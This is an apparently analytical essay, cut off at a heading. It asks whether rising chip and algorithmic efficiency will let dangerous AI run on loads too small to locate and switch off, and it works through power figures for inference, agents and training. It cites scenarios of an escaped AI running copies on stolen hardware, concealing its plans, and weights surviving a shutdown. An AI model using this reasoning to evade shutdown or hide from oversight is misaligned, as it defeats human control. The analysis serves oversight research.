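# Falling energy per unit of AI capability and the power footprint of dangerous systems

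## The argument and the quantities it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips, and the chips run on electricity that people generate, deliver and bill for. Cutting the power is therefore a simple check on a dangerous AI system, and a strong one at a site the authorities know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce agreements on AI, falls back on complete shutdown where subtler controls leave doubt, since an operator can cut the electricity to every chip in a facility from a single point. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also keeps shutdown as a last resort, in which states switch off or disconnect their chips, let a rival's inspectors confirm it, and lose whatever useful work the chips were doing. Some writers on AI safety would go further and make the electricity system a regular layer of control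 over large AI sites.

All of this presupposes that somebody knows which load to disconnect. The argument that they will not know has four premises:

1. The energy needed for a given level of AI capability is falling.
2. A dangerous capability, held fixed while the technology improves, will therefore come to run on a few megawatts or less, in an ordinary building.
3. Nobody singles out an electric load of that size among the many others like it.
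4. The power cut then has no target, although the switch still works.

The conclusion that the target is missing follows mostly from the rest of the argument, but it also depends on the assumption that the building can't be found in any other way. Koopmanschap and Barten list several other ways it might be found, including through sales records, building permits and whistleblowers.

No single source makes the whole case, but Koopmanschap and Barten come closest. They reason that the computation needed for a dangerous capability may shrink over time, and the facility with it, until the facility's power draw looks like that of any mid-size commercial customer. They do not say when, and they are writing about detecting undeclared sites under a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) supports the claim that training requirements are falling, quoting an earlier observation that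 a given level of performance takes "less, cheaper, and more decentralized compute" each year. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Can we just pull the plug?*, raises the possibility that an escaped AI could run smaller and more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers, but gives no figure for how small they would be. Most of that answer rests on companies' reluctance to turn off a source of revenue, and on an AI that conceals its plans until it is already running somewhere else, rather than on efficiency.

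The argument is consistent with the growth of data centres because it concerns what happens to the capabilities of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, after newer models have surpassed it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that a given capability takes less and less energy, but that developers more than use up the saving by building bigger models. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

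### Power, computation and chips

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is that rate multiplied by time. Ostrovsky puts the average American household's energy use at around 29,000 watt-hours (Wh) a day. That is a steady power of about 1.2 kilowatts (kW), a useful reference point. Writing on AI and the climate mostly uses energy figures. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh (around 2,200 joules, where a joule is one watt for one second) to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

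Power is the relevant quantity for someone deciding what to disconnect, because cables, transformers and supply contracts all have to match the rate at which energy flows. A system's power footprint is the continuous power it draws at its site, including servers and cooling. Counting only the chips would greatly understate this footprint, since they account for only about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

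AI work has two phases, training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting a vast set of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both consist of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single operation on numbers with a fractional part. Ostrovsky gives about 10^26 FLOP for training a recent frontier model and about 10^14 for one chatbot reply, so a training run takes as much arithmetic as about a trillion replies.

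The internal numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, come to about 1 terabyte and fit on a portable drive. At one byte per parameter, that is a trillion parameters. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes (about three-quarters of an English word). The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of these active parameters, and a common rule of thumb is two FLOP per active parameter per token. A trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active parameters would therefore use 100 billion FLOP per token and 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token reply, which matches Ostrovsky's figure.

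Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The H100 is an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Including its share of server and cooling power, an H100 draws roughly 1 to 1.4 kW, about as much as the average American household.

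The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic, but how fast a large model runs also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI has since published an *Inference Performance Index* (2026) that takes these into account. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so an H100-equivalent of recent hardware can draw less power than an actual H100.

### From a laptop to a gigawatt campus

A laptop draws at most about 100 watts under load, yet *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that the graphics chips in consumer MacBooks can run many advanced and potentially dangerous models. A dedicated AI server draws roughly 100 times as much power. NVIDIA gives a maximum of about 14.3 kW for its eight-chip DGX B200 and lists 14.5 kW for the newer DGX B300. The older version with eight H100s draws about 10 kW, and NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* describe a typical rack as holding four of those.

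Koopmanschap and Barten give round numbers for the middle of the range. A hundred H100-equivalents draw 100 kW and fit in a 12-metre shipping container. A thousand draw 1 megawatt (MW) and use air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals and supermarkets. Ten thousand draw 10 MW and need large water-cooled plant. At the top of the range, Epoch AI lists the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, at about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) and 700,000 H100-equivalents. It was the largest known AI data centre in mid-2026, and the record doubles every ten months.

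| Load | Continuous power | Chips | Average US households with the same draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | up to about 0.1 kW | built in | less than a tenth of one |
| One AI server | 10–14.5 kW | 8 | 8–12 |
| Rack of four H100 servers | about 40 kW | 32 | about 33 |
| 12-metre container | 100 kW | 100 H100-equivalents | about 80 |
| Small data hall | 1 MW | 1,000 H100-equivalents | about 800 |
| Mid-size data centre | 10 MW | 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 8,000 |
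| New Carlisle campus | 1.1 GW | 700,000 H100-equivalents | about 900,000 |

The household column is the power divided by 1.2 kW. New Carlisle's power comes to nearly 1.6 kW per H100-equivalent, somewhat more than the range above, so conversions between chips and watts are accurate to within a factor of two at best.

### One copy, many copies, or the training run

Which row a dangerous AI system belongs in depends on whether "system" means one running copy of a model, a large population of copies, or the training run that produced the model. People who disagree about pulling the plug often mean different things by the word.

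Running one copy of a frontier model takes little power. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that such a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on a cluster of "only a few". Memory figures support this, at least for open models. A DGX B200 holds 1,440 gigabytes across its eight chips, more than enough for a terabyte of weights, so one copy of a model that size would draw about 14 kW before cooling. A closed model may well need more, but even one spread over seven of these servers would draw only about 100 kW, the same as the container.

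Gigawatt campuses are so large because very many people want answers at once and because developers want to train the next model. New Carlisle's 1.1 GW could power some 77,000 copies, each running on one 14.3 kW DGX B200, though this crude estimate ignores cooling and leaves nothing for training. In one hour at full power, the campus uses 1.1 billion Wh, enough for about 1.8 billion short chatbot messages at 0.6 Wh each. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. The size of a campus is almost no guide to the power that one copy needs, and shutting down a campus would not stop a copy running in a container elsewhere.

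Some dangers, however, may require many copies of a model, or one copy working on a problem for a very long time. Barnett writes that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference computation, running it that way may be feasible only on large clusters that are already monitored. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems outside human control, notes that the reasoning of frontier-level agents currently passes through a small number of cloud providers. The power footprint of threats that need many copies or long runs could stay in the megawatts or far above, so a power cut would have a target for longer.

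Training also draws a lot of power, but only temporarily. At 1 to 1.4 kW per chip, Barnett's figure of 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs implies a draw of 10 to 140 MW, and some recent runs have used more chips. Cutting the power before the run finishes can prevent the model from being completed. After training, the model is a file of about a terabyte, and ordinary training practice leaves many copies and intermediate versions on different machines. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. A power cut at this stage stops the computation but leaves the files intact, so anyone with the weights and a few suitable chips can run the model elsewhere.

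Each of the four premises depends on different estimates. The premise that energy per unit of capability is falling depends on two yearly gains. Chips do roughly 40% more computation per joule each year, according to Epoch AI (the hardware gain), and a fixed capability takes less computation each year, by a factor of 3 to 60 in the estimates Barnett cites (the algorithmic gain). The claim about megawatts depends on how much power a running model and a training run each need now, and on how far those gains will lower those needs and other factors will raise them. Whether anyone singles out loads of that size depends on the thresholds at which utilities and regulators study or register a customer, and on what is visible from outside the building. Testing the claim that the target is missing means working out which dangerous systems a power cut could still reach.

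## Working out the power a running model draws today

The power needed to run one copy of a model depends first on memory. The weights must fit into some number of chips, the chips sit in servers with a known power rating, and cooling adds to the total. The speed at which the server produces tokens then determines how much output that power yields, and lets us compare the result with published measurements, most of which give energy per request.

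Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral AI released in December 2025, is a good worked example. NVIDIA lists it at 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token.

### Memory and the smallest machine

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 3 takes 1,350 gigabytes (GB). Operators usually round the parameters to fewer bits before running a model (quantization), which loses some accuracy. Mistral Large 3 then takes 675 GB at 8 bits and about 340 GB at 4 bits. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, tells customers to allow slightly more, 700 and 350 GB. Each token uses only 6% of the parameters, but all of them have to be in memory because the next token may need a different 6%.

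An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, an H200 has 141 GB and a B200 has 180 to 192 GB, depending on the variant. Eight H100s hold 640 GB, which is enough for the 4-bit version of the model but not the 8-bit one. vLLM is a widely used program for running models. Its set-up guide, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, recommends eight H200s for the 8-bit version. For the 4-bit version it recommends four B200s, with contexts below about 64,000 tokens.

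The context is everything the model takes into account when it produces the next token, such as the conversation so far or the files a coding agent has opened. For each token of context, the model keeps intermediate results in memory to avoid computing them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and its size depends on the model's design. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, keeps about 258,000 numbers per token. At one byte each, a context of 100,000 tokens takes up 26 GB.

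An eight-chip DGX B200 has 1,440 GB of memory, so a 4-bit copy of Mistral Large 3 leaves nearly 1,100 GB for context. If the model's cache takes as much memory per token as Llama's, about 40 separate contexts of 100,000 tokens will fit. One server can therefore serve dozens of users or agents at once from a single copy of the weights.

### Why one request wastes most of the machine

Mistral Large 3 needs 82 billion FLOP per token, by the rule of two FLOP per active parameter. The chips in a DGX B200 can do roughly 3.6 × 10^16 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 440,000 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit.

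The tighter limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move weights from its memory to its arithmetic units. A model writes its reply one token at a time, and the chips must read all the active weights again for each token. At 4 bits each, the 41 billion active weights take up about 20 GB. The eight B200s together can read about 64,000 GB a second, so a single request could generate at most about 3,100 tokens a second. The rate is far lower in practice because the chips also have to exchange results. Even at the maximum rate, more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity would go unused.

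Operators recover much of this capacity by batching, which means processing many requests together so that each weight is read once for all of them. In a mixture of experts, the gain is smaller for small batches because different requests need different weights, and a large batch reads nearly the whole model at every step. This server can read 340 GB about 190 times a second. A batch of 100 requests yields 100 tokens per step, which raises the ceiling to about 19,000 tokens a second for the whole server, although each user waits longer for each token.

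Real throughput is lower still. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) collects benchmark results for fully loaded servers. The closest match to Mistral Large 3 is DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. It ran on ten H100s, because eight lack the memory to hold it at 8 bits, and produced 1,300 tokens a second with 500-token prompts and 2,000-token replies.

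Long prompts sharply reduce throughput. In the same collection, Llama 3.1 405B generated about 3,660 tokens a second with 500-token prompts but only 370 with 20,000-token prompts, for replies of the same length. The server must process the whole prompt before beginning the reply, and the larger cache leaves room for fewer requests at once. This matters a good deal for agents, which work with very long contexts.

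### From the server to the site

Busy servers draw less power on average than their rated maximum. Based on earlier studies of data centres, Oviedo and colleagues assume that servers running inference draw about 70% of the maximum, which would be 10 kW for a DGX B200 rated at 14.3 kW.

Cooling and losses in power conversion add to the computing equipment's power draw. Data centre operators measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computing equipment. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older or company-run ones. The higher figures are probably more realistic for someone hiding a few servers in an ordinary building.

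At a PUE of 1.2, one DGX B200 accounts for 12 kW of site power at typical load and 17 kW at full load. A megawatt would run 83 of these servers at typical load or 58 at full load. In an older building with a PUE of 1.6, the full-load number falls to about 44. Each server could hold one copy of Mistral Large 3, or about twice as many copies of the four-chip version.

These counts leave out the network equipment, storage and spare machines of a large service. To scale up from one server to a fleet, Oviedo and colleagues multiply energy by a further 1.31, which allows 10% for networking, 10% for spare servers and 8% for demand that varies over the day. A standalone installation could run without most of this overhead.

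Epoch AI's figure of 40% for the chips' share of site power gives another check. The eight B200s in a server are rated at roughly 1 kW each, so a 40% share implies 20 kW of site power per server, or 50 servers per megawatt. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher share for Google's own machines, with 58% of the energy going to active AI chips, 25% to the ordinary processors and memory that support them, 10% to idle machines and 8% to site overhead. The difference is probably due in part to Google leaving out networking between machines and running its data centres at a PUE of about 1.09. These shares put site power at about 1.7 to 2.5 times chip power.

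### Energy per token

Dividing power by throughput gives energy per token. Ten H100s, including their share of the server, draw at most about 12.5 kW. At 70% load and a PUE of 1.2, they account for 10.5 kW at the site. At 1,300 tokens a second, each token takes about 8 joules.

Newer chips use less energy per token. Oviedo and colleagues cite measurements on B200s from the ML.ENERGY benchmark, which runs models under realistic load and mostly records the energy of the AI chips alone. DeepSeek-R1 used 7.45 Wh for an average reply of 11,287 tokens, or 2.4 joules per token. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, used 3.32 Wh for 8,968 tokens, or 1.3 joules per token. Scaling both figures up from the chips to the whole site gives roughly 2 to 6 joules per token. Mistral Large 3 is almost the same size, so its figure should be similar. If so, a DGX B200 drawing 12 kW at the site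 would produce 2,000 to 6,000 tokens a second.

Counting FLOP alone would give a far lower answer. At its peak rate, a B200 would need less than 0.02 joules for the 82 billion FLOP in one token. Real inference on long replies takes around a hundred times as much energy per token, so the worked example uses measured throughput.

### Larger models, including closed ones

Mistral Large 4, the 2026 successor, has 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take 525 GB, so it also fits on one DGX B200 and draws the same 12 to 17 kW at the site. The energy per token should rise by 20% if it scales with active parameters, or by a little over 50% if it scales with total parameters.

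OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their frontier models. Oviedo and colleagues treat open models above 200 billion parameters as reasonable stand-ins for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both date from 2024, and today's best models may be several times larger. The table shows how power draw changes with model size, assuming each model runs on as many whole servers as its weights require and each server draws 17.2 kW of site power.

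| Model size and precision | Weights | DGX B200 servers | Site power at full load | Copies per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 675 billion, 4 bits | 340 GB | 1 | 17 kW | 58 |
| 1.05 trillion, 4 bits | 525 GB | 1 | 17 kW | 58 |
| 5 trillion, 4 bits | 2,500 GB | 2 | 34 kW | 29 |
| 10 trillion, 4 bits | 5,000 GB | 4 | 69 kW | 14 |
| 10 trillion, 8 bits | 10,000 GB | 7 | 120 kW | 8 |

Even the model in the last row, about ten times the size of Mistral Large 4 and at twice the precision, draws well under a megawatt. The spread in power comes from memory requirements alone, so it does not depend on any assumption about speed. A developer might well use more servers per copy to give faster replies or hold more context, but someone who only wanted the model to run would not need them.

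### Checking against measurements

Published figures for energy per request differ by several orders of magnitude, mostly because they count different things. Google's figure is the best documented. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They measured power at the power supplies of machines in service and included idle capacity and cooling, but left out training, the external network and users' own devices. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh.

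Google calculates its "median" in an unusual way. It works out the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and reports the figure for the model that handles the prompt at the halfway point. A few very long requests to a model that uses more energy would leave the result unchanged. At 2 to 6 joules per token, 0.24 Wh (864 joules) would be enough for about 150 to 430 tokens, a plausible length for a chatbot's reply, though Google published neither the length nor the model.

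Oviedo and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, estimated energy per request from the same ingredients as the worked example. They simulated 10,000 requests, drawing reply length, server power and PUE at random from realistic ranges. The energy of one request in watt-hours is

E = PUE × P × L / (3.6 × T)

where P is the server's power in kilowatts, L the number of tokens in the reply and T the throughput in tokens per second. For a 300-token reply from DeepSeek-R1, the figures above give 1.2 × 8.75 × 300 / (3.6 × 1,300), or 0.67 Wh. Their own median for that model is 0.63 Wh. For three models above 200 billion parameters taken together, they report 0.31 Wh for an ordinary reply and 3.91 Wh for a long reasoning reply of about 5,000 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues kept the 0.31 Wh in the version that the journal *Joule* published.

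Their estimate for long replies is probably too low, as they acknowledge, because they assume steady throughput where real servers slow down. They also leave out the overhead of calling tools and managing long contexts, both central to the work of agents (programs in which a model plans, runs tools and checks results over many steps).

For agents, Spencer and Singh give 1.14 Wh per request, rising to 50 Wh when the model reasons at length before each step. These figures cover only the AI chips, and leaving out the rest of the site makes them too low by about half. The IEA took benchmark measurements of an open model with 70 billion parameters and scaled them to a task of four to six successive calls, without measuring an agent at work. But the benchmark runs one request at a time, according to Elsworth and colleagues, and Oviedo and colleagues find that such set-ups can overstate energy use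 by 4 to 20 times. It is unclear how far the two errors cancel out, and the IEA describes its agent figures as good only to an order of magnitude.

In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to just over 14,000 calls to the model, which used 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were previously processed context read back from the cache, and only 0.4% were new output. He estimated the electricity use at 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt.

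The token counts come from the logs, but the energy figure is an estimate. Anthropic publishes no energy data, so Hausfather applied three outside methods. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) supplied one of them, which derives energy per token from Epoch AI's estimates. The total depends heavily on how much energy it takes to re-read a cached token. Hausfather assumed 10% of the energy of a fresh one, mainly because Anthropic charges 10% of the price, and tried 1% and 25% as limits. At 2 to 6 joules per token, the roughly 13 million output tokens would account for only 7 to 21 kWh, so most of his total comes from handling context.

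Couch's median session with the same tool used about 41 Wh, while Hausfather's used about 600 Wh. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of tokens, which was 592,000 for Couch and about ten million for Hausfather. Both sessions used 0.2 to 0.25 joules per token, including cached tokens. This agreement is weak evidence that the rate is right, because the methods share some assumptions.

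### One agent working without pause

Dividing the energy a task uses by the time it takes gives its average power. Hausfather's 170 kWh over eight weeks averages 126 watts, including nights and weekends. On his busiest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis, he used 11 kWh, an average of nearly 460 watts.

An agent that never paused would draw more power than the average. Each call in Hausfather's log produced about 900 tokens of output and used 12 Wh. At 50 tokens a second, an assumed but ordinary speed, a call would last 18 seconds, and back-to-back calls would draw about 2.4 kW. His range for total energy gives 1 to 4.7 kW. Real agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run or web pages to load, which lowers their average draw.

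The forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests that the waiting makes a large difference. Its author first assumed that an agent doing the equivalent of an eight-hour human workday would use about 140 million tokens, but cut that to about 10 million after seeing industry data on real agents. At Hausfather's rate of 0.19 joules per token, 10 million tokens need about half a kilowatt-hour, an average of 66 watts over the eight hours.

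| Work | Energy | Time | Continuous power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, one a minute | 0.24 Wh | 1 minute (assumed) | 14 W |
| 10 million agent tokens | 0.53 kWh | 8 hours | 66 W |
| Hausfather's agents, average | 170 kWh | 8 weeks | 126 W |
| 5,000-token reasoning reply | 3.91 Wh | 100 seconds (assumed) | 140 W |
| IEA agent request with reasoning, chips only | 50 Wh | 10 minutes (assumed) | 300 W |
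| Hausfather's agent, calls back to back | 12 Wh | 18 seconds (assumed) | 2.4 kW |

One agent's share of a busy data centre's power ranges from tens of watts to a few kilowatts, depending mostly on how much context it carries and how often it waits. A megawatt could power roughly 400 agents like Hausfather's running at full speed, or about 15,000 working at the slower pace in the forum post.

### Usual mistakes

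People often mistake the power drawn by the chips for the power drawn by the whole site. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) compares the IEA's 50 Wh with the average European's total electricity use, although the IEA figure covers only chips. The article also gives Claude as its example of such an agent, while the IEA's calculation used a much smaller open model. *How much electricity does AI consume?*, a separate piece by the same author, Ritchie, doubles chip-only figures to estimate the total, and that factor of two is within the range of 1.7 to 2.5 above. Anyone who made this mistake when looking for a hidden site would expect a load about half as large as the real one.

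The energy used by the median chatbot prompt is a poor guide to how much agents use. Hausfather's 1,138 prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh at Google's 0.24 Wh each, some 600 times less than his estimate. In *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton argues for measuring energy per completed task, since a product may count both a short answer and an hour of coding as one query. That would help compare services, but the machine's power draw is still the useful quantity for a power cut.

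One user's share of a server's power is also much smaller than the power drawn by the smallest machine that can run the model. An agent averages 126 watts in a large data centre because many others share the same copy of the weights. Run alone, it would need the whole machine. For Mistral Large 3 at 4 bits, that means at least four B200s, which draw about 7 kW at full load before cooling, some 55 times the agent's share in the data centre. Serving a single request would not push the chips to full load, but they would still draw more than 126 watts. According to Oviedo and colleagues, an idle server with eight H100s draws 2.7 kW, as much as two average American households.

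## How fast chips do more computation per watt

A single copy of Mistral Large 3 needs 7 kW on chips on sale in 2025. Later chips will do the same work on less power, at a pace set by the hardware gain, which is the factor by which chips' computation per joule grows each year. Chip makers usually quote efficiency in FLOP/s per watt, which is equivalent to FLOP per joule.

### What the trend studies measure

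Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips on 16-bit arithmetic doubles every two years. The H100 can do up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule, and Meta's in-house chip, MTIA, can do up to 2.1 trillion. An older Epoch AI study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found slower growth of 26% a year, or a doubling every three years.

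Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found a faster rate. They fitted exponential curves to the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Among the best chips of each year, 16-bit speed grew by 68.7% a year and power by 8.6%, so speed per watt grew by 55.4% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. The rate per watt at which a chip can read its memory grew by only 19.4% a year, doubling every 3.9 years.

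The two groups differ mostly in what they count as a single trend. Epoch AI covers about 170 devices from many makers and tracks ordinary circuits separately from the newer ones built for AI. It reports that raw speed grew 36% a year at 16 bits, and it treats the newer circuits and number formats as additional improvements. Del Sozzo and colleagues put everything into one series and get 62% for all 102 chips.

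The study uses 32-bit speeds for NVIDIA's chips before 2016 because they had no 16-bit hardware. The arrival of 16-bit hardware, followed by matrix circuits in 2017, raised speed roughly tenfold, which creates a large jump in the study's series. Over the full 18 years, operations per joule rose about a thousandfold, from 2 billion to 2 trillion. The switch to 16-bit arithmetic can't be repeated, and without the jump the rise would be about a hundredfold, or 29% a year.

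Both studies also rely on data sheets. They divide a chip's peak speed by its thermal design power, the heat its cooling must be able to remove. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this rating is often about two-thirds of the highest power the chip draws, and a chip can hold its peak speed only briefly. The trends are reasonably good for comparing chip generations, but they don't show how much energy a real task uses.

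### Where the gain comes from

For decades most of the gain came from smaller transistors, which take less energy to switch. The wires between them have improved less. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note that the capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wire, which determines the energy needed to send a signal along it, stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. They think wires now probably use more energy than the transistors they connect.

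A second source is circuits built for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. NVIDIA's version, the tensor core, at first multiplied two 4 × 4 grids of numbers in a single step, which spread the energy used to handle an instruction over 64 multiplications. Chips still have overhead that could be removed. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, that third has about ten times as many transistors per operation as the bare multiplier.

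Lower precision saves energy because a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits. In theory, a 4-bit multiplication takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Real chips gain less. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that speed usually only doubles when the number of bits halves. Shorter numbers also mean less data to move. But they reduce accuracy, and a designer who has gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 has few halvings left.

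Finally, designers have shortened the distance data travels. Ho and colleagues put the energy of a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that of reading one bit from external memory at about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as a single operation on it. Since 2016 NVIDIA has put stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor in its main data-centre chips, and some other companies keep the weights on the processor itself.

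### The gain at constant precision

Headline figures often combine all of these sources. In 2024 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a thousandfold increase in AI computing speed over eight years, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the comparison mixes levels of precision. It starts with the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and ends with the B200, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. The B200 figure also relies on sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. NVIDIA counts the skipped multiplications as done, which doubles the nominal speed when at least two of every four numbers are zero.

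At 16 bits and without sparsity, the B200 does about 2,250 trillion operations a second, 118 times as many as the P100, which is an increase of 82% a year. But the B200 draws about 1,000 watts, compared with 300 for the P100, so performance per watt rose about 35-fold, or 56% a year. Much of this gain per watt comes from the switch to matrix circuits.

The same correction matters for Rubin, the newest generation of NVIDIA chips on sale in late 2026. NVIDIA lists 50,000 trillion operations a second per chip at 4 bits with sparsity, 35,000 at 4 bits without it, 17,500 at 8 bits and 4,000 at 16 bits. NVIDIA gives no power rating for a single chip, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* put it at 2,300 watts, up from an earlier 1,800. The table uses that figure for Rubin, 1,100 watts for the B300 and 700 watts for the H100.

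| Measure, per joule at rated power | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) | Yearly gain, H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 1.4 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 5% |
| 8-bit operations | 2.8 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 7.6 trillion | 28% |
| 4-bit operations | not supported | 12.7 trillion | 15.2 trillion | 52%, against 8 bits on the H100 |
| 4-bit operations with sparsity | not supported | not compared | 21.7 trillion | 67%, against 8 bits on the H100 |
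| Memory read | 4.8 GB | 7.0 GB | 8.3 GB | 15% |

The headline gain in computation per watt from the H100 to Rubin is nearly eightfold. Leaving out sparsity reduces it to a little over fivefold, and comparing both chips at 8 bits, which is probably the fairest comparison, reduces it to 2.7-fold. At 16 bits, Rubin is less efficient than the B300 because NVIDIA has given that format a much smaller share of the chip's capacity. Del Sozzo and colleagues assumed that 16-bit trends would also describe the shorter formats, which no longer holds for Rubin.

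The power figure is the weakest part of this comparison. The Tom's Hardware report also listed faster memory for Rubin than NVIDIA now does, so the final power rating may have changed too. At 1.8 kW, the yearly gains would be 7 to 10 percentage points higher, and the 8-bit gain would be 36%.

### Memory and the gain for generated text

When a model writes text, reading the weights for each token takes far more energy than multiplying them, so peak arithmetic is the wrong measure of efficiency. With Mistral Large 3 at 4 bits, reading the 41 billion active weights for a single request takes about 0.8 joules per token at 5 picojoules a bit, while the arithmetic takes about 0.01 joules. In a batch of 100 requests, the reading energy falls to about 0.14 joules per token, but doubling the efficiency of the arithmetic would still save only about 4% of the combined energy.

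Measurements on real chips show the same imbalance. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip specialised in generating text, reports that an H100 uses about 1 picojoule per operation when arithmetic keeps it busy, and 10 to 1,000 times as much when it serves only a few requests. When several H100s shared a model, they used 32% of their peak memory bandwidth. They reach full bandwidth only when reading blocks of more than about 1 GB, and the blocks get smaller when a model is split across chips or its weights are rounded to 4 bits. Lower precision therefore saves less than the number of bits suggests.

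Idle circuits also use power. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI chips from several makers, found that the H100 still drew 50–60% of its rated power while generating text with a small Llama model. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) concludes that a watt used for memory bandwidth yields more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic. Memory bandwidth per watt is the slowest-growing figure in the trend data, at 19.4% a year, and it grew by only about 15% a year from the H100 to Rubin. If efficiency in generating text improved only at the 19.4% rate, ten years of progress would cut the energy needed about sixfold, compared with 29-fold at Epoch AI's 40% a year.

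Operators probably get a gain somewhere between the two rates. Large batches do more arithmetic for each weight read from memory, and storing weights in fewer bits lets the same bandwidth carry more of them. As a rough check, the previous section's estimates for DeepSeek-R1 are about 8 joules per token on H100s and 4 to 6 joules on B200s, after adding the energy used by the rest of the site to the B200 figure. The chips came out two years apart, so the gain is 15–40% a year, though the two estimates used different methods and reply lengths.

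NVIDIA projects that a Rubin rack will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its Blackwell predecessor, based on one open model working with long prompts. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a company presentation raised the figure to as much as thirty times. The advantage grows with the speed each user gets, because an older rack can give one user very fast replies only by serving few others at the same time, which wastes energy. Someone running a hidden system who accepted slow replies would therefore gain less from the new rack.

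Some measurements show faster gains. *Intelligence per Watt*, a Stanford study of small models on local machines, attributes a 5.9-fold gain per joule over 16 months to better chips alone. Because it compares particular chips over a short period, it is a poor basis for estimating a long-term rate.

A different chip design can save much of the energy used to read from external memory. The American company Cerebras makes a processor out of a whole silicon wafer, with enough memory on it to hold weights beside the arithmetic circuits. But such a machine suits steady work better than occasional requests. In *The xPU-athalon*, the Cerebras system drew 80% of its rated power while idle, and had to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

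Groq, another maker of chips with on-chip memory, needs many more chips to run a model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Groq's hardware uses 1 to 3 joules per token for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but needs 576 chips in about nine racks. A system that uses less energy per token can therefore take up more hardware, and possibly draw more power, to run a single copy of the model.

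### What hardware alone would do

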